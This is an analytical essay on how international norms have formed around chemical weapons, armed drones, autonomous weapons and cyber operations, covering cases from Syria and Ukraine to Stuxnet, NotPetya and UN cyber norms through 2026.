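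Syria amended its declaration in June, and the OPCW restored its rights in July, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs. According to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026), the Syrian state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile on 26 November. The inspections of 2013 and 2014 were worthwhile because they removed a large arsenal from a country at war, but the remaining weapons were exposed only after a change of government.

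### Tear gas in Ukraine

The convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. One reason is that soldiers under attack cannot immediately tell tear gas from a deadlier chemical, and may retaliate with one.

Russia and Ukraine have accused each other of using chemical weapons since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In May 2024 the OPCW still considered both sides' claims "insufficiently substantiated", according to the Kyiv Independent's *Watchdog*. Ukraine says a Russian drone dropped a grenade into a trench near the village of Illinka that September. It gave the OPCW a grenade shell and two soil samples, and laboratories found the tear gas CS in them, but the OPCW did not try to establish who had used it (The Moscow Times, 2024). OPCW experts returned to examine three more incidents from October 2024 (OPCW, 2025) and another from February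 2025.

In November 2026 Ukraine presented the results of its own investigation of the Illinka attack, blaming Russian troops. It said it had also documented more than 14,000 cases of Russian forces using munitions with tear gas or other toxic chemicals. *Dozens of countries call on Russia* (2026), a Reuters story in Dunya News, reports that 34 countries and the European Union responded by calling on Russia to stop. Western intelligence agencies had earlier concluded that Russian troops were using the gas to drive Ukrainians out of their trenches and then shoot them.

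Russia denies all this. Its envoy said Ukraine's report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Ukraine’s own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*. Russia has also accused Ukraine of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, in January and April 2026, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti. The presence of CS at Illinka is well established. The case against Russia is strong but comes mainly from Ukraine and its supporters, and the OPCW's three technical visits covered only five of the thousands of alleged incidents.

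RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* notes that Ukraine could invoke a stronger procedure, in which a request for assistance leads straight to an OPCW investigation. The title seems too pessimistic, since neither army is known to have used nerve agents or mustard gas on the front. But if Russia is not punished, other armies may conclude that the ban on tear gas in war is optional.

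### Violations and the durability of the ban

The deadliest chemical attacks since 1980 all hit people who could not retaliate in kind. Iraq gassed Iranians and Kurds but not the US-led coalition in 1991. Syria gassed rebel towns but did not use its chemical weapons on Israel, even when Israeli aircraft bombed Syrian territory. Decades earlier, Japan had likewise gassed Chinese troops but not American ones.

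One-sided possession does not always lead to use, though. The United States had nerve gas throughout the Vietnam War and did not use it on an enemy that had none. Weak opponents also tend to lack masks, which makes gas more effective against them, so it is difficult to tell whether an attacker chose them because they were vulnerable or because they could not retaliate. Ukraine could retaliate in kind, since any army can obtain tear gas, but it might then lose the foreign support it depends on.

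The norm against gas has a mixed record on durability. When new countries acquired chemical weapons in the 1980s, Iraq broke the norm almost at once, yet most governments responded by accepting a much stricter treaty. The norm has been weakest in wars where gas offered a clear advantage. Iraq and Syria used it when their wars were going badly, and Syria used it again after 2013 despite a ban on possession.

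The norm against chemical weapons has recovered from violations much better than it did in 1915, when the Allies copied Germany's use of gas within months. No other government openly claimed the right to use gas after Halabja or Ghouta. Syria denied its attacks, and Russia denies using tear gas in Ukraine. The OPCW's members gave it new powers to identify attackers after Russia blocked action in the Security Council. These responses did not protect the people of Khan Shaykhun, but they kept the Syrian government's conduct from becoming a precedent that others could cite.

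## Armed drones, 2001 to 2026

On 7 October 2001, the first night of the American war in Afghanistan, a CIA drone fired a missile at a compound where the Taliban leader, Mullah Mohammed Omar, had taken shelter. It was the first combat strike by a remotely piloted aircraft. The missile hit a vehicle outside the compound and killed several guards, according to The Dispatch's *How the U.S. Drone Warfare Program Evolved Over Two Decades*, but Omar escaped. *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike* recounts that the American general running the air war was furious because the CIA had probably ruined his chance to kill Omar.

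On 3 November 2002 a Predator drone killed Qa'id Salim Sinan al-Harithi, an al-Qaeda member, in Yemen. Drone Wars' *A deadly legacy* (2022) identifies this as the first use of a drone to hunt down one person in a country where the United States was not at war.

No treaty bans armed drones, and few governments have wanted such a ban. Even Christof Heyns, a UN investigator who criticised American strikes, said in 2013 that the lack of a pilot on board does not make a weapon unlawful. The argument about restraint has concerned who may buy drones, whom a government may kill with them, and in which countries.

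### Three countries

By mid-2014, only the United States, Israel and Britain were known to have used armed drones in combat, according to *Limiting Armed Drone Proliferation* (Zenko and Kreps, 2014). China and Iran had deployed some but not fired them. British forces had carried out 299 drone strikes in Afghanistan by July 2013, and human rights groups attributed 42 strike missions to Israeli drones in the Gaza war of 2009. Israel did not let its press report openly on its armed drones until 2022, so it is unclear whether the United States ever had a monopoly. If it did, that monopoly lasted only a few years.

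Many American drone strikes were part of ordinary wars. Drones carried out 875 of the 3,800 air strikes in Syria between August 2014 and May 2015, according to the trade magazine R&D World. The strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia were much more controversial. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 57 strikes there under George W. Bush and 563 under Barack Obama, mostly by drones. It estimated that the strikes under Obama killed between 384 and 807 civilians.

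The American government admitted to far fewer civilian deaths than the Bureau estimated. It said 473 strikes between January 2009 and the end of 2015, including some in Libya, had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants, while the Bureau's range for the same years was 380 to 801. But Airwars' *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016) points out that the two sources nearly agreed on the minimum number of people killed, which the government put at 2,436. They seem to have disagreed mainly about which of the dead were civilians.

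The US government said it strongly preferred capturing suspects to killing them. Zenko and Kreps found three known capture attempts and 194 drone strikes between September 2011 and early 2014. Obama said his government had come to see drones "as a cure-all for terrorism". A drone puts no pilot at risk, and none of the countries where these strikes took place could retaliate with drones, just as Ethiopia could not retaliate with gas when Italy gassed it.

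### The legal argument

Before September 2001 the American position was more restrictive. A 1976 presidential order banned government employees from taking part in political assassination. In July 2001 the American ambassador to Israel, Martin Indyk, publicly called Israel's killings of Palestinian militants extrajudicial and said his government did not support them.

After the attacks of 11 September, American officials argued that the United States was at war with al-Qaeda and its allies wherever they operated, and that killing an enemy in war or in self-defence was not assassination. They also said that the government of the country where a strike took place had either consented or was "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat itself. In a paper leaked in 2013, the Justice Department stretched the usual condition that a threat be imminent, arguing that the government did not need clear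 evidence that a specific attack would take place in the immediate future.

Many lawyers reject this reasoning. Drone Wars' *Twenty years of drone targeted killings* explains that, outside an armed conflict, human rights law permits lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary to save someone from imminent danger. In February 2014 the European Parliament said that a drone strike outside a declared war was illegal unless the country concerned or the UN Security Council had agreed to it.

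### Rules that each president could change

Obama issued a set of rules, the Presidential Policy Guidance, in May 2013. Outside war zones, a target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, and capture had to be impossible in practice. Officials also needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt.

It is hard to tell how much the guidance restrained anyone. Strikes in Pakistan had already fallen from more than 120 in 2010 to about 50 in 2012, and Obama reportedly exempted Pakistan from the requirement of an imminent threat. In 2017 Donald Trump replaced the guidance with looser rules that dropped this requirement everywhere, and in 2019 he cancelled Obama's order that the government report civilian deaths each year. American forces reported 63 air strikes in Somalia in 2019. Joe Biden tightened the rules again, and Trump loosened them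 soon after he returned to office in 2025. That year the United States carried out more than 100 air strikes in Somalia, some with crewed aircraft.

In January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, a senior Iranian general, at Baghdad airport. Earlier targets had belonged to armed groups, but Soleimani was a state official, and Iran replied within days by firing ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq. From September 2025 American forces attacked boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that they said were carrying drugs. These attacks, by drones and other aircraft, had killed more than 100 people by the end of the year.

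The guidance therefore bound only American officials, and only as long as a president wanted it to. Truman's control over the atomic bomb had the same weakness, but his successors kept that control in place.

The United States also sought limits that other countries would share. In October 2016 it issued a joint declaration on the export and use of armed drones, which more than fifty governments eventually supported. They agreed that international law applies to armed drones, that exporters should consider a buyer's record, and that exports should be reasonably transparent. The declaration was not legally binding and added no new prohibitions. China and Israel, two of the biggest exporters, did not join, and neither did Russia.

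### Export controls and the sellers who ignored them

The strictest limits on drones came from the Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven governments set up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its members apply a "strong presumption" against exporting any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The larger American armed drones fell into this class. But the regime is voluntary, and each member interprets it as it likes. China, Israel and Iran never joined, although Israel said it followed the principles, and China followed some of them.

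The regime restrained the United States more than its competitors. Israel exported $4.6 billion worth of drone systems between 2005 and 2012, most of them probably unarmed, while American exports came to less than $3 billion. The United States refused to sell its larger armed drones to Pakistan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates bought from China instead, Pakistan built its own drone, reportedly with Chinese help, and Turkey developed the Bayraktar TB2 and became a leading exporter. The refusals probably delayed these countries by some years. They may also have encouraged Turkey to build its own industry, though Turkey might have done that anyway.

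Some American officials worried that an exception for drones would weaken the controls on missiles, while others thought that selling to allies would give the United States some say in how they used the weapons. The second group gradually won. A policy of February 2015 allowed armed exports case by case to buyers who promised to obey international law. In 2018 Trump made sales easier, and in 2020 his government decided to treat drones that flew slower than 800 kilometres an hour as falling below the regime's main threshold. In September 2025 his second administration went further and began to review exports of large drones as it would those of crewed aircraft.

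The nuclear powers had prevented most transfers because all the main suppliers came to want the same thing. Drone suppliers, however, were competing for customers, so a supplier that held back lost the sale.

### How drones spread

Zenko and Kreps expected armed drones to spread slowly. A Predator needs satellite links, good intelligence and airfields near its targets, and even Russia, France and Italy had not managed to put such a system into service. Two years later, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016), in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, counted almost a dozen countries with armed drones. In *Drone Proliferation* (2017), CNAS, a Washington research institute, reported that more than 30 countries had armed drones or were developing them, and that at least 90 had unarmed ones.

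China sold armed drones to countries that the United States would not supply, and several soon used them. Iraq and Nigeria attacked insurgents at home. In April 2018 a Chinese-made drone reportedly operated by the United Arab Emirates killed Saleh al-Sammad, the political leader of the Houthi movement in Yemen. Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy Armenian tanks and air defences in 2020. By 2025 the maker of the Turkish TB2 said it had sold the drone to more than 30 countries.

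Iran supplied a cheaper weapon, the Shahed-136, which flies to a set of coordinates and explodes there. Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukrainian cities in 2022 and then built its own version. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia was making about 2,700 a month.

Small drones have spread furthest. Soldiers in Ukraine attach explosives to quadcopters that cost a few hundred dollars and steer them through a video headset. Ukraine made around 2 million drones in 2024, and its defence ministry planned to buy 4.5 million of the headset type in 2025. Anyone with a commercial quadcopter and a grenade can make an armed drone, so possession is fully diffuse, and a list of countries with armed drones is a poor guide to who can make one.

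Armed groups took up drones early. Hezbollah sent four Iranian-made drones towards Israel in 2006, without success. In October 2016 an inexpensive drone carrying explosives killed two Kurdish soldiers fighting the Islamic State. In January 2024 an Iranian-backed militia used a drone to kill three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. After more than twenty years of using drones without fear of a response in kind, the United States could no longer rule one out.

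### Did American practice set a precedent?

Obama and his aides said that the United States was setting precedents that other countries might follow. CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* similarly argues that secrecy may have made sense while only the United States had capable armed drones, but became dangerous once other countries could copy that secrecy. If they were right, early possession by one country encouraged permissiveness rather than restraint.

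Other countries now do the same thing, but that is not enough to prove the point, since they may have had the same reasons. Better evidence would be governments repeating American legal arguments, or using drones to kill people they would previously have left alone or tried to arrest. It would also help to know whether other governments object less than they used to.

Britain is the clearest case. In August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of the Islamic State, in Syria, where Parliament had not approved military action. The prime minister, David Cameron, acknowledged that this was new for Britain in modern times and justified it as self-defence. In January 2017 the attorney general, Jeremy Wright, set out a broad test, close to the American one, for when Britain would regard a threat as imminent. Turkey wrote to the Security Council in July 2015 to defend its military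 action in general, not drones in particular. It said that Syria was neither able nor willing to stop attacks from its territory, echoing what the United States had said about Syria ten months earlier. Drone Wars lists Britain, France and Turkey among the countries that have taken up targeted killing by drone.

But two of these three are close American allies, which often share legal arguments, and the practice is older than the American drone programme. Israel openly killed Palestinian militants from helicopters in 2000, and Indyk's criticism did not stop it. Russian agents killed a former Chechen leader with a car bomb in Qatar in 2004. Neither government needed an American example. But American objections to Israeli killings lost most of their force once the United States was doing the same.

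China is an ambiguous case. In 2013 a Chinese anti-drug official said that his bureau had considered using a drone carrying 20 kilograms of dynamite to kill Naw Kham, a drug trafficker hiding in Myanmar. The bureau dropped the idea because it had orders to take him alive. The plan suggests that Chinese police had come to see the American method as an option, but no official is known to have cited the United States as a justification. At the United Nations that year, China complained that drones fell into a "blank space in international law" and were open to abuse. In 2025 the United States was killing suspected drug traffickers from the air.

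Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann doubted that drones would change as much as people feared. In their summary for War on the Rocks, *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (2016), they argue that the drones of the time flew low and slowly and were easy to shoot down. Such drones would work in places without serious air defences, such as Yemen and the tribal areas of Pakistan, but would rarely matter in wars between states or help one state coerce another. Surveillance drones might even calm a border dispute by making surprise attacks harder. The three worried more about dictators, who could use drones against their own people without having to persuade many soldiers to fire. Kreps had helped write the more pessimistic 2014 report, which predicted that drones would make clashes between states more likely.

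This argument has held up unevenly. Russian air defences drove most of the TB2s away from the front in Ukraine within months, which fits the argument. Governments have also used drones in civil wars. In January 2022 an Ethiopian drone strike on a camp for displaced people in Tigray killed more than 50. But drones have become central to a major war between states. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia by lorry and used them to attack bombers on airfields far from the front. An army can afford to lose most of its drones if each one is cheap enough. The 2016 argument placed too little weight on this, though it included a warning that swarms of small drones might one day overwhelm air defences.

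Even where it was right, the argument was about military effects, and a weapon can change what governments consider acceptable without changing the balance of power. The argument does also offer another explanation for the pattern of strikes. If drones work best against people without air defences, governments would have used them on insurgents and exiles whatever the United States had done first. The American example probably influenced what governments said more than whom they attacked. It gave them a legal case they could reuse and made it harder for the United States to object.

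### Autonomous weapons

Most research on norms, including Finnemore and Sikkink's, looks at public argument and negotiation. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) argue that norms also grow out of what armed forces do when they design, test and use weapons. In their account, officers and engineers settle on what works efficiently, and over time this can come to seem the right way to behave, without public debate.

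Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Harop, an Israeli flying bomb, can search for a target and dive into it. The American military's 2012 directive on such weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but leaves much of what counts as appropriate to be settled in practice.

The theory fits drones fairly well, since targeted killing began years before the published rules. But Bode and Huelss present it as a research programme, and it is hard to test. Armies may repeat a practice because it is useful, without believing that it is right, so an observer who counts every habit as a norm will find too many. Drone strikes also left a record of public justifications, the kind of evidence that the older research uses.

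Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms such as blinding lasers. By November 2017, 22 countries wanted to ban autonomous weapons in advance, but none was a major developer of the technology. Support for some kind of rule has since grown, with 163 states backing a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). That is far more than the third of all states at which Finnemore and Sikkink think norms tend to reach a tipping point.

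The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. António Guterres, who had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, asked them for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed to begin negotiating one. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Reuters, 2026) reports that about 100 countries were in favour and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures.

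Any one of the 128 members can block a decision. After talks that ran into the early hours, they agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. According to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference's president, Julien Thöni, said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Campaigners blamed Russia above all. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that it might fall short.

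Deen links the demand for a treaty to the drones now in use in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and several African wars, but people still steer most of them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to choose and strike targets on their own have appeared in only a few instances. Governments therefore still have some time to agree on a rule before armies depend on such drones. But the governments developing autonomous weapons already expect to need them, unlike the delegates who banned gas shells in 1899.

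## Cyber operations, 2007 to 2026

In late April 2007 Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Over the next few weeks, floods of junk internet traffic knocked out the websites of Estonian ministries, banks and newspapers. Estonia blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The attacks injured nobody and the websites recovered, but other governments saw how easily a political dispute could lead to attacks on a country's banks.

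A cyber operation breaks into or disables someone else's computers to steal information or do damage. Theft came first. Aanonsen (2025) recounts in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* that hackers linked to Russia took thousands of sensitive documents from American government and military computers between 1996 and 1998. Hackers linked to China raided American arms companies between 2003 and 2006. In September 2007 Israel reportedly disrupted Syria's air defences before bombing a target there, and Georgian government websites went down around the time of the 2008 war with Russia.

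No country had a monopoly on cyber weapons. Mazanec wrote in 2015 that the United States, China, Russia and Israel had the most sophisticated cyber weapons, and that more than thirty countries had begun to include such weapons in their military planning.

### Why nobody can count the holders

A cyber weapon usually depends on a flaw in a particular piece of software. An attacker who knows of a flaw in a rival's power station may be able to switch the station off, but only until the owner repairs the flaw. A government can therefore have a weapon against one target and not another, and can lose it overnight without knowing. It cannot prove to a rival that it has the weapon without prompting the rival to look for the flaw. Inspectors would have little to count, since governments also use the same people and computers for spying and defence.

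Malicious software, unlike a bomb, often survives its use, so a cyber attack may also give the victim a copy of the weapon to study and reuse.

Attackers hide by working through computers in other countries, and they can plant false clues. The software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code that made it look North Korean, but the American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. Reciprocity works badly when attackers are hard to identify, because a victim that retaliates quickly may hit the wrong country.

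The number of holders also depends on the kind of attack. Almost any government or criminal gang can flood a website with traffic or lock up a company's files, so possession of these abilities is diffuse. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) notes that some non-state groups have shown abilities that only states used to have. But an operation that breaks specific machinery inside a guarded plant takes years of intelligence work and testing, and probably only a few holders can manage it.

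### Stuxnet

The United States and Israel are widely believed to have carried out the first known cyber attack that physically destroyed equipment, although neither has officially admitted it. The target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. By the usual account, which rests largely on journalists' interviews with American officials, Israel was pressing to bomb the plant and President George W. Bush wanted an alternative to war or slow diplomacy. The software, known as Stuxnet, was discovered in 2010.

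The Natanz plant enriched uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin very fast. Its control system had no internet connection, so somebody probably carried Stuxnet in on a removable drive, perhaps unknowingly. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes the attack. The centrifuges' motors normally ran at up to 1,064 hertz (cycles a second). Stuxnet drove them towards 1,410 hertz for fifteen minutes, about the speed at which an aluminium rotor flies apart. It then returned them to normal, waited 27 days, and slowed them sharply for fifty minutes. After another 27 days it repeated the sequence. It also switched off the warnings, and according to Aanonsen the operators saw old recordings of normal readings on their screens.

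The best-known estimate is that Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 centrifuges, out of a peak of 8,692. Albright and colleagues based it on international inspectors' reports, which showed Iran replacing that many in late 2009 or early 2010. They were cautious about blaming Stuxnet, because the centrifuges were fragile and up to a tenth could fail in an ordinary year. Stuxnet may have destroyed no more than the plant would have lost in a bad year anyway, and a batch of badly made parts could also have contributed. However, the speeds written into Stuxnet closely match this type of centrifuge, and President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that malicious software had damaged "a limited number" of them.

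Iran's output of enriched uranium rose during the same months, though it stayed well below the machines' theoretical capacity. Stuxnet probably slowed the programme a little. It mattered more as an example, because two of the most capable holders had secretly sabotaged another country's industry in peacetime, when that country could do little to reply in kind.

### Iran's reply

Iran soon acquired that ability. In August 2012 an attack wiped the data on about 35,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. From then into 2013, repeated floods of traffic disrupted the websites of large American banks. American officials attributed both campaigns to Iran.

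*Iran- Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ*, a secret memo from April 2013, is the best evidence of Iran's motives. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, wrote it to prepare its director for talks with GCHQ, its British counterpart. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked it, and The Intercept (2015) published it. According to the memo, intercepted communications indicated that the bank attacks were retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear sector. It also says that Iran's own oil industry had been attacked in April 2012, four months before the attack on Aramco, and that Iran had shown "a clear ability to learn" from others.

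This is good evidence of retaliation and fairly good evidence of copying. The Council on Foreign Relations counts Stuxnet among the attacks Iran was avenging, but the memo does not name it. Aanonsen notes that others have explained the bank attacks as a response to American economic sanctions. Iran might also have built up its cyber forces without provocation.

There is less evidence that Stuxnet made such attacks seem acceptable. Russia acted against Estonia without Stuxnet's example. Iran denied attacking the banks and did not claim a right to do so, whereas Britain and Turkey defended their strikes in Syria with arguments similar to the American ones. States that operate in secret give few public justifications that later attackers can reuse.

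Stuxnet damaged only equipment that matched its intended target. Iran did not copy that care when it attacked banks and an oil company, which are civilian targets. The Americans may have meant Stuxnet to show that a cyber attack could be precise, but Iran seems to have learned mainly that such an attack could do damage without starting a war.

### Leaked tools and NotPetya

Despite widespread fears in 2010, others mostly could not reuse Stuxnet's code, because its destructive part worked only on the equipment at Natanz. Tools that attack common software are much easier to reuse. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. The following April it released one that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

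Two governments apparently used the tool within eleven weeks. In May 2017 a program known as WannaCry, which the United States and Britain attributed to North Korea, locked computers around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital and other health trusts. On 27 June a more destructive program, NotPetya, spread from a hijacked update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It demanded a ransom, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It soon reached companies far from Ukraine, including the Danish shipping line Maersk, and some in Russia. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

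In February 2018, the United States, Britain and several allies blamed Russian military intelligence for NotPetya, the costliest cyber attack known at the time. The penalty was mild given the damage. The United States later imposed sanctions and charged six Russian officers, none of whom has stood trial.

The NSA had not meant to share its tools. Governments could keep nuclear weapons from spreading partly because a thief would have to carry off heavy, guarded objects. But a thief can copy a program without removing the original, then publish it. A country that wants to keep others from getting a cyber weapon therefore has to keep the code secret as well as refuse to sell it.

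### Eleven voluntary norms

Russia first raised the subject at the United Nations in 1998. For years, small groups of government experts did the work. The most important group finished in June 2015, and its twenty members included experts from the United States, Russia, China, Israel, Britain and France. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) recommended eleven norms. States should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power supply, or harm the emergency teams that respond to cyber attacks. They should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful attacks, and they should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and encourage people to report software flaws.

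The list restricts using cyber weapons and passing them on, but does not forbid having them. It is voluntary, and its rule on infrastructure covers only acts "contrary to its obligations under international law". Governments disagree about what those obligations are, and only 37 states had published their views by October 2026 (Khotcholava, 2026, *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*).

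States readily approved the norms. The General Assembly told all countries in December 2015 to be guided by them, and two further UN groups reaffirmed them in 2021. In July 2025 a working group open to every member state reaffirmed them again and agreed to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. The UN General Assembly's *Open-ended Working Group on Security of and in the Use of Information* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote on 1 December, endorsed the plan. Finnemore and Sikkink think a norm tends to reach a tipping point when a third of all states support it. Formally, these norms have far more support than that, including from the most powerful states.

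The Global Mechanism first met in March 2026, for an organisational session. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* reports that delegates left without agreeing on an agenda, partly because Russia and Iran wanted changes. They agreed on one in July, at the first full meeting. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a week of discussion about ransomware, undersea cables and AI systems that find software flaws. Two working groups on protecting critical infrastructure were due to start on 7 December.

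The forum decides by consensus and cannot investigate anyone. Global Partners Digital (2026), a campaign group, warned in April that the consensus rule could paralyse the forum if members treated it as requiring unanimity. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, proposes that governments review one another's conduct, as they already do on human rights. Russia wants binding agreements instead, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Mazanec compares an earlier Russian campaign for a complete ban on cyber weapons to Soviet campaigns against the atomic bomb, which Moscow ran while building its own bomb. He adds that Russia may mainly want a rule against foreign propaganda.

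### Power grids, hospitals and telephone networks

In December 2015, the General Assembly endorsed the norm on infrastructure, which had been written by a group that included an expert sent by Russia. That same month, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. A second attack blacked out part of Kyiv a year later. The United States has charged Russian officers over both attacks.

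Hackers have also prepared for attacks that have not happened. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had gained access to American energy, water and transport systems so that they could disrupt them in a crisis, and in some cases had kept that access for at least five years. China denied this. In 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States was planting software in Russia's power grid. Meyer calls the practice evidently widespread and says the norms have often been "honoured in the breach". Read strictly, the rule forbids only damage and disruption, so a government could argue that an idle program in a rival's power station does not break it.

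Criminals have done most of the known harm to hospitals. In May 2021 a gang attacked Ireland's health service, which had to shut down its computers nationwide. In 2024 another gang attacked a company that processed blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital later found that the resulting delays had contributed to a patient's death. The norms apply to these cases only indirectly, through each state's duty not to let others use its territory for attacks. Western governments accuse Russia of tolerating such gangs as long as they leave Russians alone.

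Telephone and internet companies have become targets of sabotage and spying. An hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, an attack disabled the satellite modems of thousands of customers across Europe, including parts of the Ukrainian army. Western governments blamed Russia. In December 2023 hackers shut down Ukraine's largest mobile phone company for several days, and Ukraine blamed Russia for that attack too. In a campaign that became public in 2024, Chinese hackers entered several American phone companies and seem to have wanted information. The UN norms do not clearly forbid such spying, and the United States also spies on foreign networks.

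Governments almost always deny such attacks, but denial is weaker evidence of a norm here than it was with gas. Spies deny their work whether or not anyone thinks it wrong, and denying an attack carries little risk when proof is hard to find.

### The agreement between Obama and Xi

In September 2015 the United States and China, two of the leading holders, reached a narrower bargain. The United States had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing designs and trade secrets for Chinese companies. It charged five Chinese military officers with doing so in May 2014, and in the summer of 2015 it signalled that it was preparing sanctions. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, he and Barack Obama announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of business secrets to give its own companies an advantage. Each remained free to spy on the other for national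 security.

China gave up something useful to avoid sanctions and a spoiled summit. Reciprocity in kind had little to do with it, because the American government said it did not steal secrets for American companies. The United States therefore gave up almost nothing, and it could not easily have retaliated by starting to steal them. The two leaders did not have to persuade a large conference first. China then made a similar promise to Britain in October, and the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, adopted the principle in November.

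The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that intrusions had fallen steeply. It tracked 72 groups it believed were Chinese and counted fewer than ten successful break-ins in May 2016, down from about sixty a month in early 2013. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The American charges may have prompted it. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and pursuing corrupt officers, some of whom had probably been hacking for private profit. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, and it noted that the remaining groups had become more careful and more skilled.

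The agreement may still have helped to keep the numbers down, since the threat of sanctions backed both the charges and the promise. But the agreement did not last. In November 2018 a senior NSA official said China had gone well beyond its terms, and the next month the United States charged two more Chinese hackers with stealing business secrets. By then the two countries were fighting a trade war, and the threat of further economic penalties had lost much of its force. China has always denied breaking the agreement.

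### Mazanec's forecast

Mazanec's 2014 study of how norms develop around new weapons predates all of these agreements. He predicted that limits on cyber weapons would have trouble emerging and might never spread widely. His main reason was that three powerful states, China, Russia and the United States, each expected to gain more from cyber attacks than from giving them up. Secrecy also made it hard for governments to judge how useful the weapons would become, so they preferred to keep their options open. He thought modest rules had the best chance, especially those that applied the existing laws of war to cyber operations.

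Mazanec argued against James Forsyth and Billy Pope, who had written that competition would leave the great powers no choice but to cooperate. He looked at six attacks between 2007 and 2013 and pointed out that four had hit civilian targets.

His forecast has been more accurate about conduct than about diplomacy. The UN experts agreed on their eleven norms the summer his article appeared, and no government has openly rejected them since. But attacks on civilian infrastructure continued, the agreement between Obama and Xi broke down once it no longer suited China, and governments accept that the laws of war apply but still disagree about how. The norms also limit conduct rather than possession, as he expected.

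His explanation is harder to test than his forecast. Whether a state keeps a promise or breaks it, one can say that it followed its interests at the time. A better test would be to look for a government that passed up a clearly useful attack because it thought the attack was wrong, but secrecy would probably hide such a decision.

In *Bad News*, Mazanec also argues that the United States set an example of restraint during its atomic monopoly, and that it is too late for any country to do the same with cyber weapons. The American example seems to have had little effect on Stalin. The United States, which Mazanec considered the most sophisticated cyber power, was also the most likely creator of Stuxnet. If it had been the only country with cyber weapons for a few years, it might have carried out more operations like that one.

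### Attacks below the level of war

Several scholars think this gloom is misplaced, because cyber attacks have never done what people feared. In 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Thomas Rid disputed such warnings in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, arguing that cyber attacks could even reduce violence, since they let governments sabotage and spy without killing anyone. In *The Myth of Cyberwar*, Gartzke (2013) doubted that cyber attacks would matter much unless armies followed them up, because the victim can usually repair the damage.

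The record since then mostly supports them. No cyber attack is known to have caused deaths on the scale of even a small war. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer attributes this to a trade-off attackers face between speed, intensity and control. Stuxnet was controlled but took years to prepare. NotPetya did enormous damage, but its creators could not keep it out of their own country.

This may not amount to restraint, because if cyber weapons cannot do much more than they have done, governments have had little to hold back from. Russia's war in Ukraine supports this explanation. From October 2022 Russia attacked Ukraine's power stations with drones and with missiles, which were more effective than hacking. Reluctance to cut off civilians' electricity therefore cannot explain why its hackers did not do more.

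Fear of escalation may explain more of the caution between the great powers. The United States announced in 2011 that it might answer a cyber attack with military force, and neither Russia nor China has knowingly caused a large blackout there. Jason Healey, who once worked on cyber policy in the White House, suggested in 2022 that states had kept their attacks small because they were unwilling to take greater risks, and that Russia might become willing if it feared defeat. If he is right, this restraint depends on how desperate governments are and could disappear in a war between major powers.

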